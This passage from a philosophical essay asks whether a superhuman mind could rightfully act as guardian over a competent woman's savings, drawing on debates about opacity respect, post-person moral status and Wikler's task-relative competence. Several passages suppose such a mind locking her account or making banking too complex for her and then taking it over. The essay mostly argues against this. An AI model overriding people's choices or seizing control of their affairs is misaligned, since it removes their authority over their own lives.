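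The second thought is more troublesome, because it doesn't depend on her abilities. A mind that barred every human from putting life savings into a restaurant would satisfy the formula above, since it would treat the woman and her neighbour alike without assessing the abilities of either. Opacity rules out certain reasons for interfering with people, but a uniform ban doesn't need those reasons. Carter needs the further premise, which he supplies in the interview, that persons are due freedom as agents and equal freedom as equal agents. Anyone who favours benevolent guardianship will dispute this premise, so opacity can't settle the savings example by itself.

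It does restrict the mind in some cases where a right against coercion would not. Bennett argues for a strong presumption against courts forcing dangerous repeat offenders to take drugs that make them less likely to offend. In his view, the main wrong is acting on knowledge of what would alter someone's behaviour, rather than the coercion or the intrusion. A superhuman mind could know this about the woman and use it without touching her account, by choosing the one phrase that would make her give up the restaurant.

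This also creates a difficulty that tactful humans rarely face. Suppose the mind can give its warning in two equally honest ways, and knows that she will invest after hearing one but not the other. It then has to choose between them knowing what she will do. Bennett thinks courts should respond to the category of the offence rather than the offender's psychology, and a similar approach might work here. The mind could give her the warning it would give anyone making such an investment, and accept her decision.

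### Fellow citizen, doctor or state

Whether respect requires opacity depends on the relationship, so a defender of guardianship by a superhuman mind will probably compare the mind to a doctor. Doctors look inside people for their own good, and this isn't considered disrespectful.

A doctor may examine someone who comes to her or who shows signs that something is wrong, but skill at diagnosis alone doesn't entitle her to do so. A brilliant neurologist who assessed strangers on the bus and then took charge of their bank accounts would not be acting as their doctor. The mind may tell the woman how sound her financial judgement is, in as much detail as she likes, if she asks. It would be acting like the neurologist if it assessed her uninvited, without any sign of a problem, and then took charge of her money.

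Treating the mind as a fellow citizen would give the woman more protection. On Carter's twofold account, it would then owe her opacity about her basic capacities, as her neighbour does. But Carter ties opacity to settings in which we think people should be treated as equals. The dispute is about whether the woman and the mind should treat each other as equals, and the mind's defender can deny that they should.

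The comparison with a state is harder to answer. A government knows far more than any citizen and has far more power, yet Carter thinks it owes opacity to everyone it governs. The duty therefore doesn't depend on the two parties having equal ability or power. A mind that can lock people's accounts has power over them much as a government does, and that power seems a better guide to what it owes them than its intelligence. The comparison undercuts the claim that the size of the gap releases the mind from the duty. It doesn't prove that the mind must leave the woman free, because a state can show opacity and still pass paternalistic laws that apply to everyone.

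Even then the duty might have exceptions. Bennett doubts that respect has absolute priority and leaves open whether some consequences would be bad enough to justify forcing drugs on an offender. But his cases involve serious harm to other people, while the woman is risking only her own money.

A mind could also let the woman invest her savings for the wrong reason. It might consider her incapable of sensible decisions but indulge her, as a parent lets a child spend pocket money on sweets. Carter discusses a similar attitude in connection with toleration, which involves judging something negatively but choosing not to act on the judgement. He thinks even toleration violates opacity respect if the negative judgement is about someone's basic capacities as an agent and affects how one treats her. His example is the "tolerant racist".

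## Whether beings above us could have a higher moral status

Carter's argument covers everyone who has passed a single minimum threshold. If there were a second, much higher threshold, a superhuman mind above it could ignore the differences among human beings, as Carter asks, and still have a higher moral status than any of them. Philosophers call a being with a higher moral status than persons a *post-person*, and people like us *mere persons*. Most of the debate about post-persons comes from bioethics, where philosophers were asking how genetic enhancement might affect human equality.

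### Buchanan's case for a single threshold

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan defends what he calls the *moral equality assumption*, that all beings with the characteristics sufficient for personhood have the same moral status.

Buchanan follows the Kantian tradition in treating the capacity to be accountable for reasons as the crucial characteristic. Accountable beings can give reasons to one another, respond to them and answer for what they do. If engineers gave a sheep this capacity, its status would rise to that of a person. Making it a better reasoner than any human would then make it an enhanced person but would not raise its status further.

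Buchanan defends the line by arguing that once a being can respond to reasons, others must reason with it instead of manipulating it, need a special justification for coercing it, and can properly hold it responsible. He can't see how having more of this capacity could make a comparably important difference. As in Andersson's defence of Rawls, the capacity matters because it lets someone take part in an activity. Buchanan adds that nobody has explained what a higher threshold would be like, though he admits that this could be a failure of imagination.

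### DeGrazia's second threshold

David DeGrazia (2012) asks readers to imagine the year 2145, when part of the human population has genetically enhanced itself. Its members typically learn ten to twelve languages. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, and they judge as well under stress as at leisure. They give in to temptation so rarely that they regard weakness of will as a psychological disorder. They see unenhanced people as different in kind, because those people are biased, deceive themselves and predict the results of their choices badly.

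Many people believe that animals count morally but that we may sacrifice them for a large enough benefit, whereas persons are almost inviolable. DeGrazia calls this the *Respect Model*, and he thinks it can't stop at one threshold. A well-trained dog comes when called and doesn't bite friends of the family, so it is accountable for a little of its behaviour. Defenders of the model still give the dog a lower status than a person because it is so much less accountable. But the people of 2145 could say the same of us, since we are haphazard moral agents compared with them. DeGrazia claims only that they would have about as much justification for ranking themselves above us as we have for ranking ourselves above animals, not that they would be right.

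Anyone who dislikes this result can give up levels of status altogether, which DeGrazia tentatively prefers. On his *Interests Model*, every being that can feel has moral status because it has interests, and none has more status than another. If four people and a dog are in a sinking lifeboat that can hold only four of them, the people should throw the dog overboard even though its status equals theirs, because it would lose less by dying.

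Buchanan replies that the people of 2145 would be more admirable than we are but not higher in status. He holds that even the cleverest dog is not accountable for reasons at all. He also argues that DeGrazia must choose between two unattractive positions. If more accountability always means more status, there are indefinitely many grades of status, including grades among human beings. If there are only a few thresholds, DeGrazia must explain where the higher one lies.

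In *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), a response to his commentators, DeGrazia grants that Buchanan makes a decent case about dogs. DeGrazia's original article had a better example, a young child whom adults can expect not to hit other children. Children clearly become accountable by degrees. But most people think a small child has the same moral status as an adult, so the example doesn't show that being only slightly accountable gives someone a lower status.

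The demand to say where the higher threshold lies is less damaging than Buchanan suggests, because nobody can say exactly where the lower one lies either. But DeGrazia does need to explain what becomes possible at the higher threshold. The people he describes do the same things we do, only far more reliably, so it is hard to reject Buchanan's description of them as admirable equals.

Adopting the Interests Model might not help mere persons much. Thomas Douglas, an Oxford philosopher, points out that one being can be owed more than another either because its interests matter more or because it has more or stronger interests. DeGrazia's model excludes only the first possibility. The people of 2145 would probably have many more interests than we do, and stronger ones, so a hospital could favour them even though everyone had the same status.

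### Agar's argument from the statuses we know

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, goes further than DeGrazia. Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that post-persons are possible and probably would have a higher status. He begins with a distinction that he takes from Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*. Let *M(c)* be the status of a being with capacity *c*:

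- With a **strong threshold** at *t*, *M(c)* is the same for every *c* above *t*.
- With a **weak threshold** at *t*, *M(c)* stays the same for moderate increases above *t*, but a much larger increase could raise it.

A language school uses weak thresholds when it sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. It ignores the differences among intermediate students but still has an advanced class. If personhood is a weak threshold and all human adults fall within the moderate range, they can be equals even if someone far beyond them has a higher status. The woman with the restaurant plan and her neighbour would be equals under either kind of threshold, so their equality is no evidence against post-persons.

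Agar draws on Jeff McMahan's view that inviolability comes in degrees, which would allow post-persons to be more inviolable than persons. If it were never permissible to sacrifice a person, no being could be more inviolable than a person. But most people would allow the sacrifice of a few workers at a nuclear plant if that were the only way to save a town. So it would be right to sacrifice an innocent person to save some number of lives, and it might still be wrong to sacrifice a post-person to save the same number.

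Buchanan's remaining objection is that nobody can describe the higher status. Agar replies that we should expect this, because anyone who really understood the reasoning that made post-persons special could do some of it, and would therefore be a post-person, though not a very capable one. He compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, since someone who really understands it can work through the main steps of the proof. He recommends that we defer to minds that reason better than ours, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1.

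Agar then predicts that such minds would recognise a moral status above that of persons. Philosophers already recognise three levels of status: rocks, animals that can feel, and persons. There is no upper limit to practical reasoning, so a vast range of possible minds lies above ours. Agar thinks it unlikely that all the levels fall within the small part of the range we know.

Rocks, sheep and persons are a small sample, as Agar acknowledges, and they don't lie along a single scale. A sheep differs from a rock because it can feel, and a person differs from a sheep because she can answer for what she does. Each step adds a new kind of capacity, so the pattern gives some reason to expect another level of moral status if another new kind of capacity exists, but much less reason to expect one from a great deal more practical reasoning. The comparison with mathematics is also weaker than it looks,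 because a mathematician can prove to a patient listener that 0.999… equals 1, while on Agar's account a post-person could never fully explain its status to us.

Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, claims that the Respect Model requires a higher moral status rather than merely allowing one. Terrill accepts Buchanan's view that nothing ranks above full moral status, and infers that if post-persons exist, they have full status and mere persons have only partial status. But Terrill defines post-persons as beings with a higher status and assumes that they exist, which is what Buchanan disputes. Terrill also reclassifies human capacities as "rudimentary" once more sophisticated ones appear, even though an adult would be just as able to give and answer reasons after the first post-person arrived as before.

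### Whether it would be wrong to create them

Agar thinks it would be wrong to create post-persons, even if they always treated us exactly as morality required, because morality might permit them to sacrifice us as we sacrifice animals. At present, we sacrifice animals for great benefits such as medical breakthroughs, but we may sacrifice a person only in an extreme emergency. Post-persons might find humans especially useful as experimental subjects because the two are closely related biologically. Agar concludes that we should avoid this risk, since we have no duty to create such needy beings.

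Whether post-persons could permissibly sacrifice us for benefits depends on why it is wrong to sacrifice persons. One explanation is that persons can reason practically, in which case we would keep our protection because we could still reason. The other is that persons have the highest status of anyone involved, which would no longer be true of us once post-persons existed. Agar prefers the second because beings of higher status seem free to use lower ones, as when we feed carrots to rabbits or test drugs on monkeys. But the first explanation fits these cases too, since carrots can't feel and monkeys, on the view he is discussing, lack practical reason. His examples therefore give no reason to prefer the second.

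Douglas is sympathetic to the idea that post-persons are possible, but he disputes that creating them is wrong. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), he calls mere persons' increased liability to permissible harm a "meta-harm". Agar expects nothing to make up for this loss, because monkeys have gained so little from the existence of humans. Douglas answers that humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar stipulates that post-persons never mistreat anyone. He argues that the right comparison is with a world where humans treated animals only as morality allows, and that animals might be no worse off there than in a world without us.

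Creating post-persons might not be wrong even if mere persons lost more than they gained. Douglas imagines an observer with godlike powers who can add persons to a world that contains only animals. The animals would be worse off, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives. It isn't clear that adding the persons would be wrong, and the same may be true of adding post-persons to a world of persons. If people could become post-persons and remain themselves, the change would also benefit them.

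Douglas's 2013 article gives a more exact version of this response. He first argues that Buchanan fails to answer the objection that enhancement could create beings of higher moral status, and that their existence would harm unenhanced people by making them less immune to permissible harm. In his own reply, Douglas grants that unenhanced people might lose some immunity, but denies that the distribution of immunity across all beings must become worse overall.

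Invented numbers show how both could be true. Suppose a rat has an immunity of 1, and the woman and her neighbour have 10 each. The neighbour then becomes a post-person with 20, and the woman falls to 9. She has lost immunity, but the total has risen from 21 to 30. Someone who wanted immunity to be equal would call this a worse distribution, but they should also object to the large gap between people and rats. Douglas's response is about whether the world as a whole gets worse, so it gives the woman no protection of her own.

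### Three routes to superhuman standing

In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel asks how any being, including a future AI system, might come to matter more than a human. It might have much more of something that already counts, such as the capacity for pleasure, for rational thought or for a flourishing life. Schwitzgebel thinks there is plausibly a threshold above which having more doesn't raise a being's moral status. People with intense joys and sorrows don't deserve more consideration than calm people, and more rational people don't deserve more than less rational ones. If humans need only enough of these capacities to matter equally, a being with vastly more would still be our equal.

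He sees two ways around this obstacle. A being might have so much more of the capacity that it differed from us in kind, as DeGrazia suggests. Or its status might be equal to ours in principle while its interests carried more weight in practice. Utilitarians already treat humans and mice this way, since they count equal pleasures equally but expect humans to have richer ones.

A being might instead have a capacity that humans lack and can't imagine. A sea turtle can feel pain but can't consider ethical norms, and perhaps we are missing something just as important. People who think that only one thing confers moral standing can reject this possibility, but Schwitzgebel argues that anyone who thinks several things confer it has no clear reason to believe that humans have them all. Such a capacity would fit the pattern of known moral statuses better than a large increase in reasoning does, because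 each known step up in status adds something new. But this supports only the claim that such a capacity might exist, and a superhuman mind could be far more intelligent than any human without having it.

The last route concerns beings that can't be clearly counted as one or many. Schwitzgebel imagines one that can split into a hundred copies at will and later merge them again. There may be no definite answer to whether it deserves the consideration due to one person, to a hundred, or to some number in between. An egalitarian who gives each person equal weight might then have to give this being more weight than a single human for some purposes, without thinking that any part of it was superior to a human.

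### From higher status to guardianship

Suppose that one of these routes succeeds, so that a benefit to the superhuman mind counts *k* times as much as the same benefit to the woman. If the two of them need the last dose of a drug, the mind has the stronger claim whenever

*k* × *B*(mind) > *B*(woman),

where *B* is how much each would gain from it. In the savings example, however, the whole benefit of locking the account is supposed to go to the woman. *B*(mind) is zero, so *k* has nothing to multiply, however large it is. The mind could bring its status to bear by claiming the money for a project of its own, but it would then be using her and not acting as her guardian.

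Being uncountable doesn't give a superhuman mind the right to treat the woman as a ward either. A hundred neighbours might outvote her about a new road, but they have no more right than one neighbour to lock her account for her own good.

A more serious threat is that the woman might lose some of her moral protection. In DeGrazia's story, some of the enhanced people think they may sacrifice mere persons whenever that would do the most good. If the woman had no stronger protection than this, the mind could lock her account on the same grounds, because doing so would make her better off. But this argument assumes she has no right against people who promote the good, and a strict utilitarian already believes that about everyone, whether or not post-persons exist. Agar's narrower version of the demotion would let post-persons sacrifice her for their own benefit, so it wouldn't justify locking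 her account, which doesn't benefit them.

DeGrazia separates moral status from paternalism. He stops his young daughter from drinking alcohol and drags his dog to the vet, and neither case raises the serious problem that overruling a competent adult would. He attributes the difference to adults' developed capacity to make their own decisions rather than to moral status, since competent adults and young children have the same status.

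Terrill denies that we would stand to post-persons as children stand to adults, because a child normally grows into an adult, but a mere person doesn't normally grow into a post-person. Terrill gives this as a reason not to grant us the status of post-persons in advance. The difference also means that a superhuman guardian couldn't justify its control over us as a temporary stage before full independence.

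Buchanan expects morally enhanced beings to understand how much we value running our own lives, and thinks this would limit their paternalism. He even suggests that giving up our place at the top might be worthwhile if they treated us this well. But the woman's freedom would then depend on their sympathy, which protects her no better than the understanding Williams asks for.

### How much intuitions can prove here

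Nobody has met a post-person, so these arguments rely heavily on how readers react to a description, and the wording can shape the reaction. DeGrazia's people of 2145 resemble very bright and fair-minded humans, and most of us admire such people without thinking they have a higher moral status. Readers might have been more deferential if DeGrazia had described angels. Schwitzgebel's unknown capacity can't prompt a useful reaction, because nobody can imagine having it.

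Self-interest also distorts our reactions to the idea of a higher moral status. DeGrazia suspects that we reject the idea partly because we dislike it. Douglas suspects DeGrazia of the same bias, because DeGrazia counts it in the Interests Model's favor that no one could have a higher status than ours. Mere persons would welcome that conclusion, but its appeal to them isn't evidence that the model is true.

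People can be confident in their judgments about moral status and still be wrong. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* describes the usual view today, that ordinary adult humans all have the same moral status. Many slave owners were sure this view was false, even though they saw the people they were judging every day.

DeGrazia's challenge to the Respect Model is less vulnerable to these doubts than the rest of the debate, because it starts from what people believe about dogs and applies the same reasoning to beings above us. It doesn't depend on reliable feelings about the year 2145. But an argument of this kind can only show that some beliefs fit together badly. One reader may respond by accepting post-persons, another by raising the status of dogs, and a reader who agrees with Buchanan will look for a reason why accountability is special.

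Intuitions about being overruled draw on common experience. Almost everyone has had a parent, doctor or friend who knew better, and has felt the difference between getting that person's advice and having no choice. But those people were sometimes wrong, as all humans are, so the feeling may not be a reliable guide to being overruled by a mind that is almost never wrong.

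## Wikler's argument that competence depends on how hard the world is

A superhuman mind could become the woman's guardian without having a higher moral status if she stopped being competent. She could stop being competent without losing any ability, because the ability a person needs depends on the world she has to manage in. Daniel Wikler, an American philosopher and bioethicist, made this argument in a 1979 article and extended it to cognitive enhancement in a 2009 chapter.

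Wikler's article, *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded*, uses the term of its time for people with mild intellectual disability. Many of them hold jobs and run households, but courts and guardians stop some from signing contracts or managing their own money. The obvious justification is that they are less intelligent than the people who restrict them, and so make worse decisions. But average people are less intelligent than the gifted, and presumably make worse decisions too. Wikler asks why the gifted may not restrict average people for the same reason.

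Pointing to the size of the gap in intelligence doesn't answer Wikler's argument. Psychologists usually calibrate IQ tests so that the average score is 100, which puts someone who scores 65 as far below the average person as the average person is below someone who scores 135. If a 35-point gap justifies guardianship for the person who scores 65, there must be some further reason why it doesn't for the average person.

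### The threshold answer

Wikler finds that reason in the tasks people face. *Coercive paternalism and the intelligence continuum* (Cofnas, 2020) summarises his argument that any particular task takes a certain amount of intelligence, and having more doesn't make anyone more competent at it. A physicist's gift for equations, for example, gives her no advantage over a bus driver in paying the rent on time. Wikler held that people of normal intelligence can do everything that modern society requires of its citizens. The threshold for competence therefore falls somewhere between an IQ of 65 and 100, and there is no similar threshold between 100 and 135.

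Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, adopted this answer in 1986. It gives the threshold view the kind of justification Rawls's critics asked for, because it makes ability a condition for running one's own life.

But on this answer, where the line falls also depends on how people have organised their society. Bielby (2006), in *The Competence of Cognitively Vulnerable Participants to Consent to Biomedical Research*, gives the example of a person with a severe physical disability who could learn to cook, but only in a modified kitchen. He uses the term "societal competence" for having enough skills to get along in a particular society, so someone may lack it in one society and have it in another.

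A society could keep its leases, tax forms and medicine labels simple enough for most people with mild intellectual disability, or make them so intricate that only the gifted could manage. It could also change how much harm mistakes do, for example by giving borrowers a month to cancel a complicated loan. Following Wikler, Bielby treats how inclusive a society is as a question of distributive justice. He adds that if many people can't cope, the fault may lie with a society that serves only the exceptionally intelligent.

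### From the farm to the enhanced city

Wikler's 2009 chapter, *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement*, applies this reasoning to people of normal ability. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Wikler observes that people with mild or even moderate intellectual disability often don't think of themselves as dull on certain farms, but do as soon as they move to the city, although their minds haven't changed. The majority has arranged city life to suit itself, and those who can't keep up become incompetent there. Because the city is dangerous for them, others take away some of their rights to protect them.

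Wikler imagines that some people enhance their intellectual capacity and become the majority. They would arrange society to suit themselves, as today's majority has done, and unenhanced people would be in the position of the farmhand who moves to the city. Wikler asks whether the enhanced could rightfully restrict the others' liberties for humanitarian reasons, and he answers yes.

Wikler bases this argument on present practice. We already restrict people who can't cope with the world the majority has built, and few people think a natural right to self-determination forbids every arrangement that disadvantages less talented people. If no such right protects the farmhand from our restrictions, we can't rely on one to protect us from restrictions imposed by enhanced people.

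Wikler says that humane regimes restrict free choice only as much as needed to prevent serious or irremediable harm and to protect others. He also considers whether we should always distrust self-appointed guardians, but wonders if we would object only because we would be the wards this time.

Choosing good guardians would be harder than it is now. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* recommends that parents, professionals and legal advocates share decisions for people who can't decide for themselves. In a city where every unenhanced adult was a ward, nobody with the woman's level of ability could take part in these decisions.

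The argument also works in reverse, since someone who is sure that the enhanced would wrong us could conclude that we wrong many people with intellectual disabilities now. McDonough and Taylor's *Disabling Intervention* makes the related complaint that most philosophical justifications for paternalism towards pupils assume minds that can develop the abilities considered normal for adults, and so overlook other worthwhile ways of reasoning and communicating. Wikler's majority has the same advantage in the city, because it designs both the tasks and the test of who can cope with them.

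### An easy world and a hard one

Let *a* be a person's ability and *d* the difficulty and danger of ordinary life where she lives. On a task-relative threshold, she is competent when

*a* ≥ *t(d)*,

where *t(d)*, the ability that is enough, rises with *d*. A fixed threshold uses the same *t* in every world. The comparative view ignores *d* and looks only at how far the ablest mind around exceeds her.

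In the following invented population, the farmhand has a mild intellectual disability, and the enhanced citizen belongs to a new majority. As in the earlier examples, the fixed threshold is 60 and the margin for the comparative view is 50. The ability needed is 40 in the easy world and 200 in the hard world.

| | Fixed threshold, either world | Task-relative, easy world | Task-relative, hard world | Comparative view, either world |
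|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmhand (50) | Ward | Free | Ward | The neighbour, the enhanced citizen and the mind may overrule him |
| Woman (100) | Free | Free | Ward | The enhanced citizen and the mind may overrule her |
| Neighbour (140) | Free | Free | Ward | The enhanced citizen and the mind may overrule him |
| Enhanced citizen (300) | Free | Free | Free | The mind may overrule her |
| Superhuman mind (10,000) | Free | Free | Free | Nobody may overrule it |

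The fixed threshold goes wrong in both worlds. It makes the farmhand a ward on a farm where he copes well. In the hard world, it leaves the woman in sole charge of her savings even if she can no longer tell an investment from a loan. The task-relative threshold fits what people can do, which makes Wikler's argument persuasive. But under this threshold, the woman and her neighbour both lose their freedom when the world goes from easy to hard, even though their scores stay the same.

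The comparative view gives the same results in both worlds because it doesn't depend on tasks. It allows the neighbour to overrule the farmhand even where the farmhand makes no mistakes worth preventing. If the neighbour, the enhanced citizen and the mind all moved away, the farmhand would be free, although his life would be no easier.

Under the comparative view, guardianship also has no natural stopping place. If *M* is the ability of the ablest mind around, that mind may overrule anyone for whom

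*M* − *a* > *m*.

Only minds within *m* of the top are safe from guardianship. If *m* is zero, that means only the highest mind, or those tied for highest. The superhuman mind at 10,000 could be the woman's guardian on Monday and a ward on Tuesday if a mind at 20,000 arrived overnight. It would then be unclear which of the two should decide about her savings. If a still abler and equally benevolent mind were discovered on a distant planet, both could become potential wards.

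A defender of the comparative view could consistently say that the wisest mind should decide for everybody. But he would have to accept that a superhuman mind's ability gives it no secure right to run even its own affairs. He would also have to answer Wikler's original question by saying that the gifted may restrict people of average ability whenever the gap in ability is wide enough.

A task-relative threshold avoids this because no one loses their status as competent when an abler mind arrives, unless life also becomes harder. But abler minds may keep making life harder. The enhanced citizen can manage in a world that requires a level of 200, but she would fail in one that the mind at 10,000 had built for its own convenience.

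### Whether most adults can cope now

Cofnas objects that Wikler and Feinberg assumed that normal adults can do what modern life requires. He believes that the ability to cope, like intelligence, lies on a continuum, and that coercion may sometimes be appropriate to stop less intelligent people from harming themselves through errors of reasoning. He cites the National Adult Literacy Survey, which sorted American adults into five levels. Sixteen per cent were at the lowest level for reading documents, where a typical task is finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Seventy-seven per cent fell below the level needed to use a moderately complicated timetable to work out how long to wait for a bus. In another study, 41.6 per cent of 2,659 outpatients at two public hospitals could not understand directions for taking medicine on an empty stomach.

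These figures are less alarming than they look. They date from the 1990s, and patients at two public hospitals don't represent the whole population. In the literacy survey, a person reached a level only if she could solve its problems with at least 80 per cent accuracy, so someone who read the timetable correctly seven times out of ten would have fallen short. Few people would propose a guardian for someone who sometimes misreads a timetable and can ask the driver for help.

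The evidence counts against a single threshold for modern life as a whole. Within the same society, a large minority cannot manage some tasks, while nearly everyone can manage others. Wikler's basic claim survives if each task has its own threshold. But "normal" people would then meet some thresholds and not others, so no clean line would separate the competent majority from the rest.

Another of Cofnas's figures supports a remedy other than guardianship. Patients at public clinics read on average at the level of American sixth-graders, who are about twelve, while the standard consent forms required college-level reading. Cofnas treats this as evidence that the patients are deficient, but it is equally good evidence that the forms are badly written. A hospital that wrote them in plain English would make many patients competent to consent without making anyone more intelligent.

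*What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want to Be Protected From Neurotechnological Threats?* suggests that advanced societies seem to need ever greater cognitive capacities to manage complex processes, while ageing may reduce those capacities. If that is right, a milder version of Wikler's city could arise without any enhancement.

### The reply from classical liberalism

Michael Gentzel answers Wikler in *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023). He says classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but argues that it doesn't allow cognitively enhanced people to do the same to cognitively normal people. He suggests that classical liberalism could therefore be valuable in a future where enhancement has worsened existing inequalities.

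This reply needs an explanation of why the two cases differ. A liberal could look for one in Mill, who restricted his principle of liberty to people in the maturity of their faculties. An unenhanced adult has mature faculties even if other people have enhanced theirs, so the enhanced couldn't change her status under the principle by redesigning the city. Mill drew the line at maturity because he thought others can guide mature people by conviction and persuasion. The woman can still listen to a warning and respond to it, so the enhanced can help her without taking control.

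A liberal could also defend a fixed competence threshold by pointing out how much power a movable one would give the enhanced. They would build the city, decide what it takes to cope there, and then take charge of anyone who fell short. A fixed threshold will sometimes protect a bad decision, but it also protects people from guardians who have an interest in finding them incompetent.

The farmhand is a problem for the appeal to maturity. He is an adult whom other people can persuade, so if maturity protects the woman in the enhanced city, it seems to protect him in ours. Yet Gentzel's argument begins from the premise that liberals may restrict people who are not competent. A liberal can extend the protection to him, and perhaps should, but must then give up some of the practice that Wikler's comparison relies on. If the liberal excludes him because he can't handle city life, the threshold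 again depends on the city, and Wikler can ask why the woman should be treated differently.

Even firm opponents of paternalism leave open whether people who lack competence may be overruled. Bill Glod, who has written in defence of the freedom to make bad choices, treats people who allegedly lack competence as a separate problem. The strength of a liberal rule against overruling competent adults therefore depends on the liberal's account of competence.

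Guardianship in the enhanced city would also count as soft paternalism, which most liberals accept. As in den Hartogh's dementia example, the guardians might be unable to justify it to the person they restrict. But the woman in the enhanced city can follow Wikler's argument even though she can't follow the contracts, and she can ask who made them so complicated.

### Accommodation instead of guardianship

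Her question suggests a different reply to Wikler. If a council replaces the ramp at the town hall with stairs, it owes a wheelchair user another way in. Offering to send an official to meetings in her place would not be enough, even if the official reported her views faithfully. By the same reasoning, if the enhanced have made life too hard for the woman, they should first make it manageable for her. Guardianship would be justified only for whatever she still could not manage.

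The enhanced could accommodate the unenhanced by writing a simple version of every contract, or by letting people cancel large investments within a month. They could also give the woman an adviser whom she was free to ignore. The adviser might know everything a guardian would, but the woman would still make the decision.

Wikler has a reasonable answer, which is that accommodation costs something. Slowing a whole city to the pace of a farm would deprive everyone else of what the city makes possible. The duty must therefore stop somewhere, and a modified threshold can take account of this. Let *d*(min) be the lowest level of difficulty that the people who run a society could achieve at reasonable cost to everyone else. They may treat someone as incompetent only if

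*a* < *t*(*d*(min)).

In the hard world of the example, coping takes an ability of 200. If simple contracts and waiting periods could lower this to 90 at reasonable cost, the woman and her neighbour would be entitled to those measures and would keep control of their lives. The farmhand, whose ability is 50, would still need more help. People will disagree about what counts as a "reasonable cost", which is a moral judgement, but this standard puts the burden on those who made the world hard.

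Someone might prefer to raise the woman's ability. Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Autonomy and Enhancement*, argue that cognitive enhancement can increase autonomy, because many theories of autonomy include reasoning ability. They mean autonomy as a capacity, so their claim doesn't imply that enhanced people have stronger autonomy rights than anyone else. *On pharmacological neuroenhancement as part of the new neurorights' pioneering legislation*, which discusses a Chilean legislative project, presents fair access to enhancement technology as a safeguard against an enhanced elite controlling everyone else.

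Fair access to enhancement would help those who wanted it, but the woman might not want it. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, describes how one person's enhancement can pressure others to follow to stay competitive, which some would consider a soft form of coercion. The pressure would be far greater if refusing meant having a guardian. She would keep her rights only if she altered her brain, even though she was a competent adult before her neighbours altered theirs.

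### Exclusion from the dominant scheme

The hard world may also be better than the easy one in many ways, even for those who struggle in it. Buchanan expects enhancement to raise productivity, in a broad sense that covers anything people value. Douglas lists benefits that could reach the unenhanced, such as lower prices, faster scientific progress and help against pandemics and climate change. He compares enhancement with writing and schools, which most people are glad to have even though they did harm as well as good. Someone who can't read is at a greater disadvantage in a literate society, but she also benefits from its hospitals.

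Buchanan calls a society's main system of economic and political cooperation its "dominant cooperative scheme." He argues that choosing a scheme is partly a question of justice, because a more demanding one can produce more while shutting out people who could have taken part in a simpler one. Similarly, if the fast members of a walking club choose the route, they will cover more ground, but the slow members will have to stay at home.

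Douglas applies the point to politics. Ordinary adults generally believe they are entitled to set up democratic institutions that some cognitively disabled adults can't understand and that bar children from taking part. Beings with much more sophisticated coordination might similarly be entitled to set up institutions that no ordinary human could take part in effectively. Douglas says this "might be thought" but doesn't endorse it. He counts this exclusion as a possible harm of enhancement, but denies that such harms are obviously decisive, since the benefits could outweigh them.

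People can be excluded from an economy without becoming wards. Monks who take no part in the surrounding economy can still run their own monastery. If the enhanced left room for a simpler human economy, with its own shops and banks, the woman could invest in a restaurant there without a guardian. She would become a ward only if she had to deal with institutions too complex for her to handle.

But excluding the unenhanced from politics would make wardship more likely. They would have no vote on how hard to make the world, even though their competence would depend on it. They would have to rely on the goodwill of the enhanced, which might depend on which traits had been enhanced. In *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues argue that some enhancements could strengthen civic virtues such as tolerance and solidarity. They also discuss the danger that unequal access could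 create a politically skilled elite that serves its own ends.

### A superintelligence that sets the difficulty

No human majority can change *d* as it pleases. Institutions take decades to reform, and nobody fully controls how complicated an economy becomes. A superintelligence might control *d* very closely. Suppose one runs the woman's bank and replaces its one-page agreements with thousand-page contracts whose terms change by the minute. It may have no bad intentions, since the new contracts could bring every customer better returns. But banking now requires an ability of 5,000 instead of 60, and the simple task-relative threshold would then permit the superintelligence to take over her account.

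A competence threshold does not protect people from a guardian who can raise it at will. But the same power takes away the guardian's best excuse for not making choices simpler. Enhanced humans could plead that simplifying their city any further would be too burdensome. A superintelligence that can write a thousand-page contract can probably also explain the woman's options on one page, answer her questions and let her change her mind for a month, all with little effort. As it becomes more capable, *d*(min) falls, and it may treat fewer people as incompetent. If it has a duty to accommodate her, a larger gap in ability can therefore weaken its claim to be her guardian, whereas under the comparative view it would strengthen that claim.

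A duty to accommodate could still be met in the wrong way. Wikler wrote only of *certain* farms, and the restriction matters because a farm with loans, pesticides and heavy machinery is complicated. The farmhand may find it easy only because the farmer deals with the bank. A superintelligence could likewise make the woman's life easy by keeping every difficult decision for itself. She would be competent at everything left to her but have no say over her savings. To protect her, the duty must require that the important decisions in her life remain hers, in a form she can understand.

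Making the world safe could have a similar effect. If the superintelligence guaranteed that no restaurant ever failed, the woman could hardly make a serious mistake with her money. But she wanted to try something that might fail, and the guarantee would make that impossible.

The threshold could also rise without any change in the tasks. Once people had seen how well a superintelligence managed money, they might start to consider the results of ordinary human judgement inadequate. If "well enough" came to mean "nearly as well as the best mind available", the threshold view would have turned into the comparative view. Feinberg wrote that a person has to be competent at living her own life by her own values as she chooses. His description helps to resist this shift, because the existence of a better investor doesn't make that task harder.

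In the savings example, the mind's arrival has also not made the decision any harder. The woman has understood the forecast and weighed it, so Wikler's argument gives the mind no reason to stop her, although it might if the mind had first made her world too hard for her to manage.

Suppose competence depended only on the ability to cope, and a superintelligence made life so easy and safe that an ability of 20 was enough. The six-year-old in the earlier example would then pass the threshold too, and would have as good a claim as the woman to run her own life. Anyone who thinks the child would still need a parent must believe that something besides the ability to cope separates children from adults.

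## What makes children wards, and whether it could apply to adults

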